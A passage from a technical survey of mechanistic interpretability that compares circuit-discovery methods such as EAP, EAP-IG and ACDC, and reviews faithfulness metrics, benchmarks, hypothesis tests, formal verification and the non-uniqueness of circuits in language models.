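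where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the separate effects, and $H_{ij}$ describes how changing one edge alters the metric's response to the other. The last term doesn't appear in either edge's own score. With 32,000 edges, there are about 500 million such pairs, and larger groups of edges can interact too.

When either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, exact patching gives both a score of 0, and a rule that keeps the highest-scoring edges drops both. ACDC keeps one of the two because it tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place.

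EAP-IG may do better still because its path changes both edges at once, so it measures the slope for one while the other is already losing its original value. If the metric is $1-(1-a)(1-b)$ and $a$ and $b$ fall from 1 to 0 together, each edge gets a score of −0.5. This advantage, which is unrelated to approximating single patches, could help explain why exact patching was not always the best method in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, although they also had to run it on fewer examples because it was so slow. They also point to the problem of scoring edges independently, but uniform gradient sampling, which evaluates many edges at once, wasn't the best method either.

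The fast methods can also fail outright. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven language models close brackets in code, where "print(str(str(454" needs three closing brackets. They first tried EAP and related approximations, and report that none gave a reasonably faithful circuit. They then used true activation patching, which took so much compute that they tested only attention heads and left all the MLP blocks in the circuit.

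Rai and colleagues mention this in a single sentence about preliminary work and give no scores, so we can't tell whether the approximations, their settings or the task caused the problem. Their main finding suggests a possible explanation, because the models appeared to choose the number of brackets by adding up weak and often unreliable contributions from many components. If no small set of edges accounts for most of the effect, a method that keeps only the highest-scoring edges will have trouble finding a faithful circuit, however accurate its scores are.

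## Checking that a circuit accounts for the behaviour

A list of high-scoring edges is only a proposed circuit. To test it, a researcher ablates every other edge and compares the output with the full network's, much as Wang and colleagues did with their 26 heads. Researchers have since standardised the calculation, used it to compare search methods, and found several ways a good score can mislead.

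### The faithfulness ratio

Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every edge carries its counterfactual activation. Suppose the network prefers "Mary" by 3 logits on the original sentence. The counterfactual swaps the giver, so the empty circuit prefers "John" by 3. If the proposed circuit prefers "Mary" by 2.4, then

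$$f(C) = \frac{2.4-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = \frac{5.4}{6} = 0.9$$

Dividing 2.4 by 3 without using the baseline would give 0.8. The baseline also means that a circuit with no preference between the names would score 0.5 here rather than 0. Wang and colleagues left the baseline out when they reported 87%. That probably made little difference, because they ablated with sentences about three unrelated names, which should leave an empty circuit with almost no preference.

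The ratio can also exceed 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit of sparse autoencoder features for one type of ambiguous sentence had a preference 3.48 times as strong as the full model's, measured relative to the empty circuit. As the researchers added more features, the ratio moved slowly and unevenly towards 1.

A score of 3.48 might satisfy someone looking for the parts that produce the right answer. But it should count as a large error in an explanation of what the model does, because the circuit must be missing parts that work against the right answer.

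### Two areas under a curve

Mueller and colleagues therefore replace the single score with two and measure each method at many circuit sizes, because a comparison at one size or one level of faithfulness can be misleading. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) gives an example. Elimadi further trained two copies of GPT-2 small, one normally and one on inputs altered to make its predictions worse, and used EAP-IG to find circuits for the Mary and John task. The table shows the smallest circuit, in edges, that reached each level of faithfulness among the sizes he tried.

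| Faithfulness | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Which model looks simpler depends on the level. At 95%, the circuit for the normally trained model contains about half of the network's edges, so it is not a small mechanism.

If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

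$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. Methods score well on it by finding components that help with the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. It gets worse when a circuit does better than the model as well as when it does worse. A method whose circuits scored 1.5 at nearly every size would have a CPR of about 1.5, which is excellent, and a CMD of about 0.5, which is poor. Mueller and colleagues test ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines.

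CMD is meant to capture the model's failures as well as its successes, but it does so only on average. The hand-traced Mary and John circuit reproduces few of GPT-2 small's errors, but because those errors are rare, this would barely affect CMD.

Both scores also give large circuits a lot of weight, since half of each area comes from circuits with more than half of the edges. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the edges or fewer and everything with 5% or more, its CMD would be between 0.03 and 0.04, close to the best scores in the benchmark. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, and someone hoping to understand a circuit would usually want fewer. The curve itself is therefore worth examining as well as the area.

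### What the benchmark found

The table gives CMD scores for some of the methods in MIB. "Harder science questions" are the more difficult part of a set of grade-school multiple-choice questions, and a dash means the method needed too much compute to run.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Mary and John, Llama-3.1 8B | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
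|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

A random circuit scores about 0.75 if it recovers nothing until it has half the edges, then improves steadily until it has them all. EAP-IG does very well against that baseline on the Mary and John sentences in all the models. Scoring whole nodes works much worse, probably because keeping a head means keeping all its outgoing edges, which quickly uses up the edge budget.

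Exact edge patching scored best on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen-2.5, so it is not a reliable standard for judging the approximations.

Scores are also worse on the harder science questions. Llama-3.1 answers 79% of them correctly, so it can do the task, but EAP-IG's score is 0.22, compared with 0.01 on the Mary and John task. Science questions draw on many different facts, so perhaps no single small set of edges works for all of them. The choice of ablation also affects the score. When EAP used average activations to find the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, its score was 0.29 instead of 0.03, because the benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual activations.

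In the 2025 shared task, three teams entered new methods for finding circuits. Arad and colleagues report that one team combined existing methods, and that its best version averaged the edge scores from EAP, two forms of EAP-IG, and an edge-pruning method that started from EAP-IG's scores. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR from 1.85 for EAP-IG alone to 2.43. CMD had little room to improve there, but on colour questions in Qwen-2.5 it fell from 0.08 to 0.04.

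A second team noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score could be positive on some examples and negative on others. They repeatedly resampled the training data, recalculated the scores, and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved part of each circuit for edges with positive scores and assembled the circuit with an optimiser instead of a greedy search. On the Mary and John task in Llama-3.1, CPR rose from 2.08 to 2.39. Arad and colleagues suggest that discarding the unstable edges works as a kind of regularisation, making the circuit depend less on the particular training examples.

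The gains were uneven. The second team's CMD on colour questions in Llama-3.1 was 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. The third team scored complete paths from input to output, and its CMD on the Mary and John task was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. The hidden test set for colour questions has only 50 examples, so small differences on that task mean little.

### Networks with a known circuit

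Measuring faithfulness can show that a circuit reproduces a behaviour, but not that the network uses that circuit to produce it. To test a search method more directly, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. Hand-traced circuits are a poor substitute because they contain mistakes.

A tool called Tracr can build a suitable network by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights. Even then, the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a compiled network that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting it to zero destroys that information, so the edge seems essential. But the edge seems unnecessary when its activation is replaced with its activation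 on another input, because the positions are the same in both.

This explains why Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm recovered the compiled circuits when it replaced activations with zeros but not when it replaced them with counterfactual activations. They compared both results with the circuit that is correct for zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that is correct for counterfactual activations as the reference, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

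Compiled networks are also unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they never store several features in overlapping directions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small transformers to contain a chosen circuit. For each network, they assigned the steps of an algorithm to particular components and trained on three goals at once:

1. The network should give the right answers.
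2. An interchange intervention on an assigned component should have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.
3. If the researcher swaps an unassigned component's activation, the output should stay the same.

Earlier training methods left out the third goal, so a network could do part of the calculation outside the components assigned to it. Suppose the algorithm computes $3x+2$ and assigns the whole calculation to one component. The network could pass every swap of that component even if other components also affected the answer. Gupta and colleagues included the third goal and trained each network until it passed all the swaps in a validation set.

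On 16 of these networks, ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which nodes to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$). EAP-IG was close to ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. Mueller and colleagues trained another network of this kind, with a circuit for the Mary and John task, and measured how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. The best form of EAP-IG had an AUROC of 0.81. Exact edge patching had 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though it did best on the real GPT-2 small.

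That is only one network, and these networks are still artificial. Each performs a single task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks. Failure on these networks is a reason to doubt a method, but success doesn't guarantee that it will work on a language model.

### How much the score depends on the test

A researcher checking one circuit should next vary how they run the test. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to substitute, and whether to treat token positions separately. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

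They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit. The score, originally 87%, ranged from below 0% to above 100% depending on the choices. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially. Scores were lower when they substituted activations from individual three-name sentences rather than averages, and when they ablated at every token position rather than at particular ones. Ablating edges at particular positions, which best matches Wang and colleagues' description, gave a median score well above 100%. Averaging over more sentences also raised the score.

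How one averages the results matters too. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives

$$\frac{(3+1)/2}{(4+0.5)/2} = 89\%$$

but calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives

$$\frac{75\%+200\%}{2} = 137.5\%$$

Wang and colleagues averaged before taking the ratio, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by taking the ratio for each sentence and then averaging. Neither average shows that the circuit is too weak on one sentence and too strong on the other. On the real data, scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. These extreme scores probably come from sentences where the model has almost no preference, so the ratio divides by a number near zero. We can learn little about the circuit from them, but the wide spread among ordinary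 sentences is a problem because it means that part of the circuit's good average comes from errors that cancel out.

Miller and colleagues don't recommend one ablation for every purpose, because the ablation helps define the task. Replacing activations with zeros tests whether a circuit includes the mechanism for deciding that a name should come next. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences takes that decision as given and tests how the network chooses the name. But they insist that researchers test a circuit as they describe it. Researchers who list edges should ablate edges, and those who specify token positions should use those positions in the test.

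### Formal hypothesis tests

A faithfulness score of 0.87 is hard to interpret without knowing what else could have achieved it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the examples. The test allows anything between 40% and 60%.
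- **Independence.** After ablating the circuit, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's score. Otherwise, some relevant information lies outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

Two compiled networks passed all three tests. The four circuits that researchers had found in trained networks did worse.

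| Circuit | Examples on which it outperforms the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated text | 3% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Mary and John | 24% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Greater-Than | 7% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Docstring | 10% | Fails | Fails | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main table lists the circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the edges mattered significantly more than the added ones. The other two circuits that were not minimal had edges that Shi and colleagues could remove with little effect on faithfulness, about 20% of all edges in the Mary and John circuit and about 50% in the Greater-Than circuit.

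The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse, but not by how much. A circuit that was 0.01 logits worse on every example would therefore fail, while a circuit with huge errors in both directions could pass. The independence test can be too lenient when the dataset is small, because a circuit passes if the test finds no relationship, and a relationship is harder to detect with less data. The circuit for repeated text, the only one from a trained network to pass, had a dataset of 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these tests miss a real failure.

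However, the Mary and John and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. They clearly include something important, even if they are neither complete nor as small as they could be.

Ablating a circuit and measuring the damage was a less reliable test. For both of these circuits, replacing the activations on the circuit's edges with counterfactual ones did more damage than replacing those on every edge in the model. Evidently, a mixture of original and counterfactual activations can disrupt a network more than a consistent set of counterfactual ones.

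### Looking for inputs that break the circuit

Averages are especially unhelpful when someone wants to rely on a circuit for safety, because a rare failure could matter most there. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the worst cases instead. For each of three published circuits, it combined 1,000 original inputs with 1,000 counterfactual ones and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's on all million pairs. These pairs included sentences with different places and objects, whereas earlier tests had used matched pairs in which, for example, both Mary-and-John sentences mentioned the same place and object.

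| Circuit | Average, matched pairs | Average, any pair | Worst, any pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.59 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

In the worst case for the first circuit, the sentence was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model predicted "Tiffany". When activations from a sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel replaced those outside the circuit, the circuit predicted "them". It predicted "them" in eight of the ten worst cases.

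The researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, because six of those ten sentences involved a kiss or a necklace. But the other four involved a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name, while the names in the counterfactual sentence are usually all men's, so the circuit may be missing components that carry information about gender. Choosing between these explanations would require an experiment that varied the object and the names separately.

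The reported divergences need some caution, because in the remaining two of the ten cases the circuit ranked the right name first, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence above 13. The changed answers are better evidence than the exact numbers. Allowing any pair also makes the test stricter than the one the circuits were designed to pass. But Wang and colleagues' explanation gives the place and object no role, so changing them outside the circuit shouldn't matter. Even with matched pairs, the worst case for Mary and John was more than 15 standard deviations above the average.

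Greater-Than held up best. In all ten of its worst cases, the circuit's top answer was the same as the model's.

A search can miss the worst input, but random sampling can still put an upper bound on how common bad inputs are. If a researcher draws 1,049 independent pairs and takes the 99.5th percentile of their divergences, there is a 95% chance that at least 99% of all pairs fall at or below that value. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 31,236 samples are enough to cover 99.9% of pairs with 99.9% confidence, using the 99.95th percentile. The guarantee applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution, so it would not cover a new object or a different sentence pattern.

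### Proving faithfulness over a range

For some small networks, a researcher can replace sampling with a proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that can prove limits on a network's output for every input in a continuous range. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network that receives the same input twice, and ask the software to prove that

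$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of a chosen input}$$

where $f_G$ is the network's output and $f_C$ is the circuit's. In a second version, the input stays fixed, and the proof covers every replacement activation that some input in the range could produce. This deals with part of Miller and colleagues' objection, since the result no longer depends on one choice of replacement value.

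Hadad and colleagues build the circuit by removing components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. They use four small image classifiers to compare this method with the usual approach of checking sampled inputs. The table shows the results when the input varied.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held over the whole range | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time for the proved circuit |
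|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held over the whole range, by construction, and needed at most about three more components. Sampling took under a second. When the replacement activations varied instead, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages held, and the proofs took 3 to 90 minutes.

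The components here are single neurons or image filters, and each circuit contains a few dozen components at most. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models. The ranges also cover only small changes to particular images, so a proof doesn't apply to a new photograph of the same object. It isn't obvious what the equivalent range would be for text, because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts.

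The proofs do help with minimality, though. Suppose a network's output is $x_2$, and a circuit computes it by combining three components with exclusive-or (XOR), which cancels anything that appears twice:

$$x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1 = x_2$$

Removing either copy of $x_1$ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the answer unchanged. A search that removes one component at a time will therefore keep both. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores lack this property. For example, adding the negative name movers lowers the logit difference. Requiring the proof of faithfulness to cover a range of inputs and a range of replacement activations guarantees the property, under some conditions on the two ranges.

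Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee that does extend to GPT-2 small, but it concerns the dataset used to find the circuit. They repeatedly delete a random part of the dataset, run an existing method such as EAP-IG on what remains, and count how often each edge appears. If each example has a probability $p$ of deletion, and an edge is included in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, the decision to include it will survive any

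$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, with a chosen level of statistical confidence. With $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, $r$ is 5. The method leaves out edges on which the runs disagree, and the resulting language circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy. But the guarantee covers only the stability of the search. If EAP-IG makes the same mistake on nearly every subset of the data, Anani and colleagues' procedure will certify the mistake.

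## When different circuits pass the same tests

Repeated searches can keep finding the same faithful circuit even when another circuit is just as faithful. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits for a task non-unique if two different ones are both faithful, and strongly non-unique if those two also share few edges. If someone then publishes one of them as "the" mechanism, the choice between them is more or less accidental.

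### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model. Méloux and colleagues instead trained a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs $A$ and $B$ is 1. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in several ways, including these two:

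$$(A \text{ or } B)\ \text{ and not }\ (A \text{ and } B)$$
$$(A \text{ and not } B)\ \text{ or }\ (B \text{ and not } A)$$

The formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. The upper one checks whether at least one input is 1, while the lower one checks whether $A$ alone is 1.

In their first approach, Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits and then for the algorithms those circuits implement. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. Each of these would count as a perfectly faithful circuit, although some may differ only by an edge that has no effect.

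They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron in it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if we count every activation above 0.3 as a 1, but it computes "and" if we raise the threshold to 0.7. Because of choices like this, each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits.

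They also started from algorithms and looked for circuits that could run them. They counted 56 formulas for XOR that could fit in a network of this depth, and tested only the two above. For each, they looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, and checked them with interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each formula, so a perfect IIA did not show which algorithm the network uses or where it runs. This is more worrying than finding 85 circuits, because IIA tests the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

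The network may be too small for this result to matter. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few cases on which a wrong explanation could fail. The number of explanations also fell when the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates, which suggests that networks trained on more tasks have fewer alternative explanations.

But making the network bigger increased the number of explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers were again only three neurons wide, so this result adds little evidence about scale.

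Evidence from language models is more mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### Copying common and rare words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied whole circuits in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model had to predict the sixth word next. The rule is the same for any words, but the researchers varied how often the words occur in Pythia's training data. Four conditions each drew words from a different frequency band, and a fifth mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for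 each model and condition, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialised. The researchers compared them using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. In the largest model, the index averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger than circuits for common ones.

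To find out whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They then added the edges specific to one band and tested the resulting circuit on every band. In the largest model, the band-specific edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others. The same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point.

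The paper describes the added edges as found for a single band. But in every model, adding them closes the whole gap between the core and the full circuit on that band, so they probably include edges that several bands share. That would make it less surprising that they help everywhere.

In the largest model, keeping only the universal core, the edges that every circuit shares, preserved just 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Including edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. When several edges can do the same job, ACDC tends to keep only one of them, so requiring an edge to appear in every circuit would probably discard them all.

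Repeated searches on the same band found circuits that varied almost as much. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit did about as well on the words from another run as on those from its own.

A common circuit test would have hidden most of this. Many studies keep whole nodes, so if a circuit includes one of a head's outgoing edges, the test leaves all of them intact. In the largest model, the universal core was right 12% of the time when the researchers kept only the selected edges. Keeping whole nodes raised its accuracy by 85 points, so a researcher using that test would have judged a badly incomplete circuit to be nearly perfect. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points.

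### Could the tests have detected two mechanisms?

To check that these tests can detect when circuits don't transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control, a task with two known mechanisms. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, a small transformer had to either copy a token from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten transformers they trained learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks did the reverse.

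The researchers ran the same search and tests on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. A circuit was right 99.9% of the time on its own rule and 57.7% of the time on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use different kinds of component. They might miss a subtler difference, such as two uses of the same edge at different token positions.

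Two other results complicate the claim that the word-copying circuits share one mechanism. In the largest model, circuits for rare words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rare ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. The pattern mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement. Even so, common-word circuits evidently lack something useful for rare words.

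The researchers also swapped activations between bands, and the four larger models gave the answer from the other prompt at least 94% of the time. But that figure is for the layer where swapping worked best, which was usually so near the end of the network that the activation may already encode the answer.

Circuits that differ in structure don't always work equally well. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own alternative circuits weren't interchangeable. In Sun's study of addition in Gemma-2 2B, the important edges depended on whether the longer number came first, and swapping the two numbers could change the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Structural differences can therefore be noise in one task and informative in another, and running each circuit on the other's inputs is a direct way to tell which.

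### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

The XOR study found many explanations by searching exhaustively. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that a flexible enough method will always find an explanation. The paper allowed any reversible function in place of the straight directions that DAS uses. Any algorithm for a task can then match any network that solves the task, with an IIA of 100%.

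The proof relies on assumptions, most of which are plausible for language models. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and every layer must have some activation that leads to each possible answer. The set of inputs must be countable, as it is for text, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the mapping works like a lookup table:

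1. Each input has its own activation, so the mapping can identify the input from the activation.
2. It works out the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input, and stores the value in a separate coordinate.
3. The researcher swaps that coordinate with its value from another input.
4. The mapping looks up the answer that the algorithm would now give, and returns an activation that makes the network produce it.

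The mapping performs all the nontrivial computation here. The network provides only a distinct activation for each input and at least one activation for each answer.

In practice, the mapping can succeed even on a network that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm whose only variable is the order of the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their nonlinear mapping reached 100% IIA on Pythia models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while a linear mapping did well only once the model had learned the task.

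The simplest way to make the claim meaningful again is to allow only linear mappings. A high IIA then supports the specific claim that the network encodes the variable along certain directions and uses it. Although small recurrent networks can encode causal variables nonlinearly, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model doing so, which makes linear mappings a sensible default.

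But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings, which sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can also link unrelated features. In one of its tasks, a mapping with more freedom than a rotation made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

A second useful restriction is to test the mapping on new data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, so the mapping had apparently memorised the names. Researchers can also compare the score with what the same kind of mapping gets on a network with random weights, as they do with probes.

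### How much a circuit changes with the data

Two searches may also disagree because their data or estimates are noisy. More data or better estimates might remove this instability. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, distinguish it from non-identifiability, in which even unlimited data would not single out one explanation.

Even exact patching gives results that vary between inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a typical edge's patching effect was about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and his co-authors then searched for circuits with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B, changing the data in three ways. In the table, "error" is how often the circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

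| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same examples | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generating new datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling disturbs circuits more than paraphrasing does, which seems odd. Resampling draws examples with replacement, so each new dataset repeats some examples and omits about a third of the originals. The rows also cover different tasks, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts.

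Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven settings gave circuits with an error of 19–20%. Two of those circuits, with 10 and 28 edges, shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). This looks like strong non-uniqueness, at least if we accept an error of 20%. On the Mary and John task, every setting gave a circuit that disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time. Those circuits also differed from one another, but the searches failed, so the circuits are not rival explanations.

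The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. None of the averages in the table is that high.

Anani and colleagues' certified circuits address this kind of instability by keeping only the edges that searches on randomly reduced datasets consistently find. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for the Mary and John task kept 12.9% of the model's edges (still about 4,000), compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG, and both were 100% accurate. The procedure uses 1,000 reduced datasets but takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search because it reuses calculations.

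Certifying that a circuit is stable doesn't show that it is unique. If two edges do the same job and each appears in half of the searches, the procedure will drop both. The universal core in the word-copying study lost most of its accuracy in the largest model, probably for a similar reason. Anani and colleagues' circuits remained accurate, so dropping edges this way can't have been a serious problem on their tasks.

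### What to do with several explanations

One response is to accept all the circuits as explanations. As Méloux and colleagues point out, an explanation may need only to predict what the network does and let us control it. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations is reasonable as long as they agree about the cases we care about. If they disagree about a new input, running the network on it can rule out at least one.

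Some explanations differ only in their level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that we can also describe it more coarsely without contradiction. Méloux and colleagues, however, kept the level of detail fixed and counted XOR explanations that conflict.

If we want a single explanation, we need stricter tests. Preferring the smallest circuit isn't enough, since neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in the XOR experiments. It would also be strange to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. They also recommend combining several kinds of evidence. In the dispute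 over modular addition, for example, researchers learned more from weights, gradients and the inputs to individual neurons than from accuracy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues instead propose treating the circuits from repeated searches as samples from an equivalence class, a set of different subgraphs that do the same job. They recommend running at least three searches, keeping the edges that appear in most of them, and making claims only about what the circuits share. In their study, the circuits shared the basic copying mechanism. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head belonged to the universal core. We can therefore say with some confidence that the model copies with induction heads, even though no single search gave a reliable list of edges.

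The equivalence class describes the results of the search, but it's less clear what it implies about the network. The model might contain several independent routes to the answer, or one main route with interchangeable parts. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, so the rest of the network probably didn't contain a complete second route. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that settling the question would require ablating several of the circuits in the same model.

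## From a circuit to a described procedure

Even when repeated searches find the same circuit, the result is only a list of components and edges. The list might include an edge from head 5.5 to head 8.6, but it doesn't show what information passes along that edge or what head 8.6 does with it. A researcher has to work this out and then test the resulting description.

Researchers usually start with one component at a time, using attention patterns and patching as Wang and colleagues did. Another common tool, the "logit lens", converts an activation $h$ from the middle of the network straight into token probabilities, as if it were the last activation:

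$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h)\big)$$

Here LN is layer normalisation and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. The result shows which tokens the activation already favours.

A label that fits some inputs may not fit others. Earlier researchers described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous token head in the Mary and John task. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

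### Causal scrubbing

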